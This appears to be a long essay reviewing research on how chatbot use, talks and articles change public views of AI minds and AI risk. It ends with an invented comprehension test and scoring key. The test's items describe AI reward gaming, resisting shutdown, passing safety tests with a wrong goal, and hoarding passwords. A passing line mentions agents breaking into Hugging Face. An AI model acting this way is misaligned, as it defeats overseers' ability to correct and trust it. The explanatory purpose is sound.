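Regular users in the Searchlight Institute's poll knew no more than anyone else about how chatbots produce their answers, but using a chatbot could still change what a person thinks AI is. Someone who used to picture a robot soldier may now use a polite chatbot to fix their spelling. They might stop picturing AI as a robot soldier, or they might still expect such robots in the distant future and think of the chatbot as something else.

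### What Americans compare AI to

*From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) is the largest record of how these pictures have changed. The researchers asked Americans for the best metaphor for how AI works and had them complete a sentence beginning "AI is like". About 1,000 people answered in each of 12 of the 16 months from May 2023 to August 2024. The researchers told participants they wanted to know how people think and were not testing accuracy. They disabled copying and pasting and removed 276 answers that looked too much like ChatGPT's, which left 11,790.

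Software sorted the answers by meaning into 50 groups, which the researchers merged by hand into 20. The table shows 10 of these.

| AI is like a … | Share of answers | Change over the period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool | 10% | No clear change |
| Brain | 10% | No clear change |
| Search engine | 9% | Less common |
| Assistant | 8% | More common |
| Robot | 8% | More common |
| Computer | 7% | Less common |
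| Teacher | 3% | More common |
| Friend | 2% | More common |
| God | 1% | More common |
| Thief | 0.5% | No clear change |

Chatbots did not stop people from picturing AI as a robot. "Robot", "friend" and "assistant" all became more common over the same months, while "computer" and "search engine" became less common. A few people described Terminators, but not every robot was frightening. One person described a robot that "tries to think" and has no feelings. The more striking metaphors remained rare, with about 24 people a month calling AI a friend and about 12 calling it a god, compared with roughly 70 who called it a computer.

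The researchers also scored every answer for anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits to non-human things. For an answer such as "AI is a teacher", a language model calculated whether "he" or "she" was more likely than "it" to appear in place of "AI". If so, the answer counted as anthropomorphic. Software scored warmth and competence from −1 to +1 by comparing the meaning of each answer with thousands of words that people associate with being warm or cold, and capable or incapable.

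Over the period, human-like metaphors became 34% more common, average warmth rose by 41% and average competence fell by 8%. The rise in warmth may be small in absolute terms. On a scale from −1 to +1, for example, a change from 0.10 to 0.14 would be a 40% rise, but few people would notice the difference in conversation. The software also misjudged some answers. It rated "Shoddy thief" and "It grinds my gears" as warm, and an answer about a friend who can't get up and leave as cold. Such errors partly cancel out over a thousand answers a month, so the trend is more reliable than any one score.

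The average competence score may have fallen because people chose different metaphors. "Computer" and "search engine" were among the metaphors that scored highest for competence, and both became less common. People who switched from "computer" to "friend" would have lowered the average even if they thought AI worked as well as ever.

Cheng and colleagues do not claim that using chatbots caused any of this. They questioned different people each month, and advertising and news coverage changed over the same period. Their participants came from Prolific, whose users know more about AI than most Americans. People who had heard of or used more AI products trusted AI more, and this measure predicted trust better than age, sex or ethnicity. But people who trust AI presumably try more of it, and the number of products only roughly indicates how much time someone spends using them.

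### A month with a warm or a cold chatbot

Surveys about AI consciousness have the same problem. Colombatto and Fleming found that people who used ChatGPT more attributed more consciousness to it, but they may have been more inclined to see a mind in it before they ever used it. To find out how chatbots affect beliefs, researchers have to assign participants to chatbots.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied a sample of 2,028 British adults that matched the census on age, sex and ethnicity. Participants talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. All the chatbots ran on the same model, Llama 3.1, but the researchers altered most of them with a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to or subtracted from the model's internal calculations to shift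 its behaviour. Adding the vector made the chatbot "relationship-seeking", so that it joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences of its own and showed interest in the user. Subtracting it made the chatbot cold and formal.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant a chatbot set to one of five levels of warmth, from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest), with the unaltered model at 0. They also randomized whether people discussed their own lives or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. About nine in ten of those who began talking to a chatbot stayed to the end, and people with warm chatbots dropped out no more often than people with cold ones.

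The table compares people who had a warm chatbot with people who had a cold one, on scales from 0 to 100.

| What people thought | Warm minus cold |
| --- | --- |
| My chatbot is more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| AI assistants seem conscious when I talk to them | +11.0 |
| AI assistants really are conscious | +4.9 |

The last row averages answers to five questions about whether AI assistants are conscious, have emotions, know that they exist, feel upset when insulted and feel pleased when thanked. The questions were about AI assistants in general, so the warm chatbots affected beliefs about systems people had not been talking to. Because the chatbots were assigned at random, they almost certainly caused the difference.

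Participants who used warm chatbots scored 4.93 points higher on a scale of belief in conscious AI than those who used cold ones. This is a difference in scale points, not the percentage of people who changed their minds, and most participants still thought AI was not conscious. Because the researchers asked about consciousness only at the end, it is unclear whether the warm chatbots raised belief, the cold ones lowered it, or both.

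An ordinary chatbot probably has a smaller effect than the figure suggests. The warm and cold groups were on average 1.5 units of strength apart, and belief in consciousness rose roughly in a straight line with strength, by about 3.3 points per unit. Kirk and colleagues also had an AI system rate the replies of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. Models became warmer over those years, and the typical 2025 model matched a strength of about +0.28. A chatbot at that strength would leave belief in consciousness only about 0.9 points higher than the unaltered model would. But that estimate applies to short daily chats over four weeks, and some people talk to chatbots for hours a day, for years.

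The experiment can't show which part of the warmth mattered. A chatbot that claims to have lived through something implies that it has a mind, and some participants may have believed it. The warm versions also agreed with users more. The model's score on tests of sycophancy rose from 37% with the vector strongly subtracted to 89% with it strongly added. Perhaps people find it easier to see a mind in something that shares their opinions.

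People whose chatbot remembered them also rated AI 4.5 points more conscious than people whose chatbot did not, and people who discussed their own lives gave ratings 5.4 points higher than people who discussed politics. Developers have commercial reasons to offer memory, and many users bring up personal matters unprompted. A third of the British participants had used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, mostly through general products such as ChatGPT.

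### Why one conversation is a poor guide

In a parallel experiment, Kirk and colleagues gave another 1,506 people a single session with one of the same chatbots and surveyed them roughly a month later. People who had talked to a warm chatbot scored only 0.88 points higher on belief in AI consciousness than those who had talked to a cold one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers conclude that people need repeated conversations before they generalise from one chatbot to AI as a whole.

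That may well be right, but the two experiments also differed in timing. People in the month-long study answered the questions on the day of their last chat, while people in the other study answered after weeks without a chat. A single conversation might shift beliefs for only an afternoon. The researchers also did not assign people to the two studies at random. To separate the effects of repetition and recency, they could have given some people one conversation and others twenty, then questioned everyone the same number of days after their last one.

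Most experiments on how people see AI last less than an hour. Like the experiments with Corion, the imaginary assistant, they measure a first reaction, which may fade, grow or stay the same as people get used to a system. The month-long study has examples of each.

In the first session, people found the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session, the advantage had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the warm chatbots and slowly came to like the cold ones more. Researchers who measured only the first session would have greatly overestimated how much people enjoy a warm chatbot in the long run. Sadness at the end of each week's conversations increased over the month, more steeply for the warm chatbots. Whether people saw their chatbot as a friend or a tool hardly changed after the first week.

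At the end of the study, the researchers told participants that the servers would be shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye. Payment was fixed, so doing this took extra time for no extra money, yet 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after one session. This is good manners more than resistance, and participants could not keep the servers on. But someone who has to decide whether to shut down a misbehaving system may find it harder after a year of daily conversation than a one-hour experiment would lead us to expect.

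### What people have heard, and which chatbots they already know

People come to chatbots with expectations. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how much a brief description of language models affects how people see them. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 Americans without special knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos or no video. Each video was under five minutes long and presented language models as either machines, tools or companions. All participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how much language models had each of 40 mental capacities, from doing computations to feeling tired.

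The companion video raised ratings of thinking (5.0, against 4.5 in the other groups) and emotion (2.2 against 1.6). It did not change ratings of hunger, tiredness and other bodily states, which hardly anyone attributed to a language model. The machine and tool videos did not lower the ratings compared with no video. It may be easier to persuade people that a language model has a mind than that it lacks one, or people who had seen no video may already have thought of language models as machines or tools.

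Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 people in August 2025 and got the same result. Before rating this kind of AI, some people answered eight factual questions with the help of replies from an invented model called Theta. The researchers had made half of the replies contradict themselves. People who had used the replies gave lower ratings for thinking than people who had not, by about 0.4 points among those who had watched the companion video and 0.5 among those who had watched the tool video. Using the replies had no detectable effect on ratings of emotion. So a bad experience can lower people's opinion of an AI's intelligence without detectably changing their view of its feelings. However, the replies were written in advance and were much less reliable than a current chatbot's, so the experiment tested the effect of disappointment more than that of everyday use.

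Ratings of thinking fell from 5.6 to 5.2 in the nine months between the two rounds, while the models improved. This is a second sign that people have become less impressed, but like the drop in competence among the metaphors, it has another possible explanation. The researchers screened the first group by how much they knew about AI and the second by how often they used it, so they may have recruited somewhat different people.

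Experience with one chatbot can also affect what people think of the next. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 Americans who used the AI companion apps Replika or Character.ai. They then invited some of these users to chat once a week for four weeks with a chatbot that had no name, face or personality. Of the 110 people who began, 84 completed the fourth chat.

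People who thought highly of their own companion also thought highly of the plain chatbot, from the first week on. The table shows how much lower the plain chatbot's average rating was than the companion's, on a seven-point scale.

| Perceived capacity | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To plan and act (agency) | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| To feel (experience) | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

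The gap in agency was larger in week 4 than in week 1. Hwang and colleagues emphasise that it shrank from the third week, like most of the other gaps they measured, and they project that people would come to see the two chatbots alike after a few more conversations. The figures support a more modest reading, because what the researchers call convergence was a partial recovery from a slump in week 2. Dropout may also have narrowed the gap, since about a quarter of the participants had left by the end, and those who disliked the plain chatbot most were perhaps the most likely to leave.

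The second row is more informative. After four conversations, people thought a chatbot with no personality was nearly as able to plan and act as a companion they had chosen themselves, but much less able to feel. Their idea of what AI can do seems to carry over from one system to another more easily than their idea of what it feels. This fits the distinction between agency and experience, although the study had no comparison group of people who had never used a companion app.

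### When users see the chatbot's instructions

Users normally can't see the instructions a chatbot runs on, so they could talk to one for years without learning what its makers told it to do. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults use a chatbot called Day, which had a hidden goal for each conversation, for a month. Sometimes Day kept probing the same subject, and sometimes it said it was bored and changed the topic. In interviews after the month, the researchers gradually revealed Day's instructions, its goals and the profiles it had built of each person.

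Before the interviews, Day's persistence made people more inclined to think it had intentions, and some felt pushed. When it changed the subject, they felt it was deliberately taking over. "It has a mind of its own," one participant said. People were partly right, since Day was pursuing goals. But the researchers had written those goals, so a participant who decided that Day wanted something for itself would have been wrong about where the goals came from.

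Learning the truth made some participants feel more in control and left others disenchanted. Yun and colleagues studied 22 people without a comparison group, so they can show that both reactions occur but not how common either is.

The puppet is also an imperfect image of how AI systems come to misbehave. A user who sees the goal written in plain English in Day's instructions may conclude that a person chose every AI's goals. But the ChatGPT update's habit of flattery came from training, so nobody could have found it by reading instructions. Showing people the instructions can convince them that a chatbot doesn't act on its own whims, but it can also strengthen their belief that programmers decide everything it does.

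### Whether users worry more about extinction

In an April 2023 YouGov poll, 63% of frequent AI users were worried that AI might end the human race, compared with 37% of people who did not use it. This is surprising, since regularly seeing a program make arithmetic mistakes might be expected to reassure people. The 26-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if only 100 of the 1,000 people polled were frequent users, the margin of error on the 63% would be a little under ten points.

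Younger people use chatbots more and could be more worried for other reasons, so age might explain some of the 26-point gap in worry between frequent users and non-users. For age to explain the whole gap, the most and least worried age groups would have to be at least 26 points apart. Suppose that 55% of people under 45 were worried, compared with 40% of older people, and that using AI made no difference. Even if every frequent user were under 45 and every non-user were older, the gap between them would be only 15 points.

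Whether younger or older people view AI more favorably also depends on the question. In this year's polls, people under 50 worried more than older people about losing the ability to make decisions without AI, but voters under 35 were less supportive of a guaranteed off switch than older voters. Cheng and colleagues found that people over 37 trusted AI more than younger adults did and described it in more human terms.

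Self-selection is harder to rule out. ChatGPT was about five months old in April 2023, and anyone who already used AI frequently was probably following the subject closely and would have come across public warnings about AI's dangers that spring. They may have been worried by what they read, and would have been just as worried if they had never used a chatbot. People who were alarmed by AI may also have tried it to see for themselves.

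Direct experience could have frightened people too. Chatbots are harder to dismiss as hype after you've watched one write a decent essay in ten seconds. In the study of nonsense from ChatGPT, novices who saw the model go wrong came to fear AI more, while experienced users were unfazed. If that pattern is general, people's fear might rise when they first use a chatbot and fall as they get used to it, and a poll taken in the first months of ChatGPT would have reached many people while they were still anxious.

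This split was measured more than three years ago, and it may since have shrunk or reversed. Frequent users are no longer a small group of enthusiasts. Among the people who supplied metaphors, users trusted AI more, but that doesn't show a reversal, because the scale measured trust in AI and what it produces. Somebody can trust a chatbot to summarise a contract and still fear what its successors will do. A new poll would have to compare users and non-users of the same age, and preferably ask users what they thought before they started using AI.

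### From beliefs about minds to beliefs about danger

Even a good poll of users would show only how worried they are. The experiments on chatbot use have measured whether people think AI is conscious, clever or a friend, but not how they think it could cause a catastrophe. Their results could imply either more fear of AI or less. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, most of the public thought that conscious AI would be more dangerous to humanity than unconscious AI, so a month with a warm chatbot might leave people slightly more afraid. But the same month also led people to see the chatbot as more of a friend, which might make them less afraid, because people do not usually expect their friends to be dangerous.

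Chen and colleagues also used a statistical analysis to group the 40 capacities by how people had rated them. "Having intentions" fell into the same group as the emotions, free will and self-awareness, while reasoning, remembering and intelligence formed a separate group. In August 2025, people gave language models an average of about 5.2 out of 7 for five capacities from the reasoning group, and about 2.2 for five from the group that includes intentions. Many users apparently see a chatbot as something that reasons well but wants nothing. Someone with that view would find it hard to see why a system might try to avoid being switched off, and a more capable chatbot would not necessarily change that.

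The kind of AI people use probably also affects how they picture it. An ordinary chatbot waits for a question, answers it and stops. If it says something foolish, the user closes the window and nothing further happens. After thousands of such conversations, a person could conclude that AI is harmless unless somebody asks it for something harmful, and that anyone can end the encounter at will. Those conclusions are mostly true of a chatbot that can only produce text, but they are a poor guide to an agent that works unsupervised for days with access to other computers, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did. Far fewer people have watched such an agent work.

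Researchers could test this by adding one open-ended question to the four-week design. At the start and end, they could ask people how AI might do great harm, if at all, and code the answers against an expert model. Some participants could use a chatbot, others an agent that books travel or manages files, and a third group neither. If agent users began to mention access and goals while chatbot users kept talking about robots, that would suggest that the kind of AI people use matters more than how long they use it.

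## What happens when misalignment is explained to people

Using a chatbot for a month can change how a person pictures AI without anyone intending it. Campaigners and researchers also try to change that picture deliberately, with talks, articles and videos about how AI could cause a catastrophe. Studies of these attempts have mostly measured how worried people were before and after, not how they pictured the danger, so they could miss someone who leaves a talk on misalignment far more frightened but still expects a machine that becomes conscious and hates us.

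### A book talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He argued for 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections Kestin had collected beforehand. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how the audience's opinions changed.

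Attendees answered the same anonymous poll before and after the event. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if AI companies went ahead largely unimpeded. They also rated their confidence in that answer and said whether reducing the risk should be a global priority. About 180 people came, and Kestin and Soares could match the two sets of answers for 89 of them.

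The median estimate rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which the paper reports as a rise from 50% to 70%. This makes the change look bigger than it was, because the middle ranges are 20 points wide and the median can jump a whole range when only a few people cross a boundary. The average rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. Agreement that the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, but it had little room to rise further.

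Newcomers moved most. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

| Prior familiarity | People | Estimate went up | Estimate went down | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

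Perhaps the newcomers heard a new argument and thought it was good. They may also have started with weaker opinions and so moved towards whatever the speaker thought. The fall among experts comes from two people.

The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and it arrived with a median estimate of 50%. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 had a median of 5%. The result may therefore not apply to people who would never go to such a talk, although self-selection did not cause the rise. The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. People who have just listened to a speaker for an hour know which answer he hopes for, and some may give it to be agreeable. Another 40 people answered only the first poll. If the unimpressed were more likely to skip the second, the 89 who answered both would look more persuaded than the whole audience. Kestin and Soares acknowledge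 the social pressure and the missing answers. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own talk.

None of the questions tested whether people understood how AI might cause extinction. The closest measure was confidence, which rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and by 0.80 among people who had known a little beforehand. People whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign of "greater clarity". It may be, but people can feel clearer about a subject without understanding it better.

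### Articles, videos and single arguments

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to make the public aware of such risks, ran the first tests of this kind around the time ChatGPT appeared. Its *Paper Summary* describes Alexia Georgiadis's study of 500 American and Dutch adults. Participants listed the events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within a century and estimated the chance that AI would do it. They then read an article or watched a video about the danger and answered again. Their average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Depending on the article or video, 26% to 64% of participants added AI to their list or moved it up.

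In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the test with 350 Americans and seven other items. Average estimates rose by 4 to 11 points, and concern by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

The participants had signed up for paid surveys rather than a talk about AI, so self-selection matters less here than at Harvard. But neither study seems to have had a control group, and people who have just read an article about AI wiping out humanity will naturally mention AI when asked again what might do so. The first study's scoring also made the article look more effective, because it counted a higher estimate as an effect of the article but treated a lower one as no change. If 20% of people had raised their estimates at random and another 20% had lowered theirs, the article would have appeared to work on 20% of them.

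In the main poll of AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, each person saw one argument that AI is dangerous. Afterwards, 20% gave a higher probability of catastrophe and 15% a lower one, while the average rose by only 1.3 points. One of the eleven arguments was a dummy that said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production, and people rated it the third most compelling. AI Impacts also asked people whether they understood the argument, but had no way to check their answers.

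The Observatory's main measures did not test understanding either, nor did its survey of public awareness. In that survey, the share of Americans who name AI among three likely causes of extinction rose from 7% in December 2022 to 34% by late summer 2026. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* counts the answer "robots" as awareness, so the figure does not distinguish people who expect the plot of *The Terminator* from people who expect misalignment.

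An experiment by Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, did have a control group. In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, she describes randomly assigning 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or none. All three articles covered both misuse and systems getting out of control, but one was frightening, one hopeful and one a mixture. The frightening article raised people's sense of the risk most, with 9% of its readers choosing the highest of seven levels, against 2% of the control group. People who had read about the same two dangers therefore ended up with different amounts of worry. The hopeful article also described ways to reduce the risk, which might explain part of the difference, and Johanna warns that the work is "highly imperfect". She did not test what readers had understood.

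Wilson tried an explanation closer to the mechanism. Readers in his pilot study spent about three minutes on an article based on an analogy by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which a child who has inherited a company must hire an adult to run it and cannot tell which candidates mean well. The analogy is a fair illustration of why good behaviour in a test proves little. Wilson reports that 52% of readers became moderately or much more concerned, but not how many could explain how the analogy applied to AI.

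*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) has the best evidence on whether a text changes people's beliefs about control as well as how worried they are. The researchers had 97 Americans read extracts from three articles on catastrophic risks, and excluded anyone who did badly on a quiz about the text. Afterwards, people thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing. The evidence was too weak to tell whether their beliefs about losing control changed, including whether people could still turn an advanced AI off. This before-and-after comparison had no control group, and the questions about control were worded differently each time, so the wording could explain some of any change.

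Hou and colleagues also asked people to describe a conversation with a chatbot, and their descriptions were more anthropomorphic after they had read the alarming extracts. The researchers call the evidence for this strong, but the data were about 2.7 times as likely if there was a real change as if there was none, which is weak by the usual standards. If the effect is real, a warning about AI could make readers picture it a little more as films do. The other 718 participants read neutral explainers, some of which said that AI systems "think" and "make decisions" while others avoided such words. The wording made little or no difference to their views. Someone explaining misalignment can probably say that a system "tries" to do something without misleading people in one sitting, though years of such language might have more effect.

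### Feeling that one understands

Most people would say they know how a refrigerator works, but in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, Waytz (2017) expects "silence or stammering" when they are asked to explain it step by step. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this illusion in 2002.

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes research in which participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood 48 things, such as a zip and a can opener, and then wrote a full causal explanation of four of them. They also answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account. When they rated themselves again, their ratings fell. People overrated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, the plots of films or procedures such as cooking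 pasta.

*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. The question "How does this work?" can mean either. This confusion may be one reason regular use of chatbots seems to teach people so little about how chatbots work.

An explanation can make the problem worse. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites a study by Chromik and colleagues in which people who read explanations of an AI system's decisions felt they understood the system, but did badly at predicting what it would decide in new cases. People who hear a clear talk on misalignment could easily overestimate their understanding in the same way. Kestin and Soares asked people how sure they were of a probability rather than how well they understood a mechanism, but neither kind of confidence shows that a person could explain anything.

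### What the greenhouse effect can teach

Climate researchers have tested explanations more thoroughly. Ranney and Clark, in *Climate Change Conceptual Change*, first surveyed 270 people in parks and a community college in California. Although 80% accepted that the planet was warming, only 12% could say even roughly that gases in the atmosphere trap heat. Nobody described the central mechanism, in which sunlight arrives mostly as visible light, the Earth sends the energy back as infrared, and greenhouse gases absorb the infrared and slow its escape.

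They then wrote a 400-word explanation that takes about two minutes to read. In several experiments, people explained global warming in their own words before and after reading this text, and raters scored what they wrote. The table gives average scores from two of these experiments. Knowledge scores run from 0 to 9, and scores for accepting that warming is real and caused by people run from 1 to 9.

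| | Before | Straight after | Some days later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge, 80 students | 3.8 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| Acceptance, 80 students | 6.2 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Knowledge, 38 people recruited online | 1.9 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Acceptance, 38 people recruited online | 6.3 | 6.6 | 6.6 |

In Ranney and Clark's study, knowledge rose by almost three points and acceptance by about a third of a point. Asking only about acceptance would have missed most of what people learned. Written explanations are also harder to fake than ratings, because someone who wants to please a researcher can tick a higher number but can't describe infrared light without knowing about it.

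The knowledge faded more over a month. High-school students who had 45 minutes of lessons on the mechanism gained about 0.9 points on a four-point scale, but only 0.3 points of that gain remained after 34 days. In a group that also learned six surprising climate statistics, 0.8 points remained.

Explaining a mechanism is not always the best way to change minds, though. In *Increasing People's Acceptance of Anthropogenic Climate Change with Scientific Facts*, Taube, Ranney and colleagues report four later studies with 845 people. Explaining the mechanism of warming did not always raise acceptance of human-caused climate change, and when it did, the effect was no larger than that of information about the consequences of warming.

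Anyone explaining AI should score people's understanding separately from their opinions. A few hundred words might well teach people how training can produce a goal nobody intended, since most start out knowing little about training.

The comparison with global warming fails on how an explanation should change people's opinions. The greenhouse mechanism is settled science, so researchers can count it as progress when people who learn it become more convinced of warming. Ranney and Clark argue that anyone who denies the problem ought to find a flaw in the mechanism or offer another one. A sceptic about AI catastrophe can do this fairly easily. In Field's survey of AI experts, 37% agreed that future AIs "will be tools without their own goals or drives", which contradicts a necessary step in the argument for catastrophe. Researchers have not agreed on their terms either. According to *Reframing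 AI Loss of Control* (2026), work on the subject often does not define control.

A fair explanation of misalignment has to include the objections, which may reduce worry. When AI Impacts listed counterarguments beneath each argument in its first, small poll, 21 people lowered their estimate of the chance of catastrophe and 7 raised it. Some of the 21 may have understood the argument better afterward.

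### A short comprehension test

The four questions below are an invented example of how to distinguish people who have understood misalignment from people who have only become afraid. People should answer in their own words, and the table is a scoring key. Someone whose picture of AI comes from films thinks the danger is that an AI will wake up and hate people, while someone who thinks programmers control AI traces everything it does to what a programmer wrote.

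1. A company trains an AI to handle complaints and rewards it for each complaint it closes. It starts closing complaints without solving them. Why?
2. An AI plans deliveries very well and its only aim is to complete them. It has no feelings, and nobody programmed it to protect itself. Could it have a reason to stop engineers from switching it off halfway through?
3. An AI has passed every safety test for six months. What does that tell you?
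4. One chatbot says it is furious with humanity, but it can only send text to a single user. Another program politely manages a company's payments and has begun collecting passwords it doesn't need. Which should an inspector check first?

| | Film-based | Programmer-control | Misalignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | It has turned against the customers | Somebody made a coding error or told it to | Training rewarded closing complaints, so it learned to close them |
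| 2 | No, unless it wakes up and wants to live | No, unless somebody programs it to resist | Yes, because it can't finish the deliveries once it is off |
| 3 | It isn't hostile, or it is hiding its hatred | It does what its makers wrote and will go on doing so | Something, but a system with the wrong goal might pass the same tests |
| 4 | The furious chatbot, because it has woken up | Whichever one somebody has told to do harm | The payments program, because extra access helps with almost any goal and makes it harder to stop |

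The second question includes the assumption that the AI has an aim and plans well, because experts disagree about whether future systems will be like that. A person who answers "yes, but I doubt anyone will build one" has understood the argument and should get full marks. None of the questions covers how likely a catastrophe is, so the researcher should ask about that separately.

Printing the three answers as options would make scoring quicker, but someone who guessed would have a 41% chance of getting at least two of the four right, though only about a 1% chance of getting them all. The examples also need to be new to the test-takers. If a speaker has already used the complaints desk, a listener can repeat the answer from memory, and Chromik's participants show that feeling you understand something helps little with a new case. A pilot could test the questions on a few people who think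 aloud, as researchers did with the radon brochures.

Suppose two people take the test after a talk. Anna's estimate of catastrophe has risen from 10% to 70%, but she says the delivery system would resist only if it woke up. Ben's estimate is still 5%. He gives all four misalignment answers, but expects engineers to catch such faults while the systems are still weak. In a poll like the one at Harvard, the talk would appear to have worked on Anna but not on Ben.
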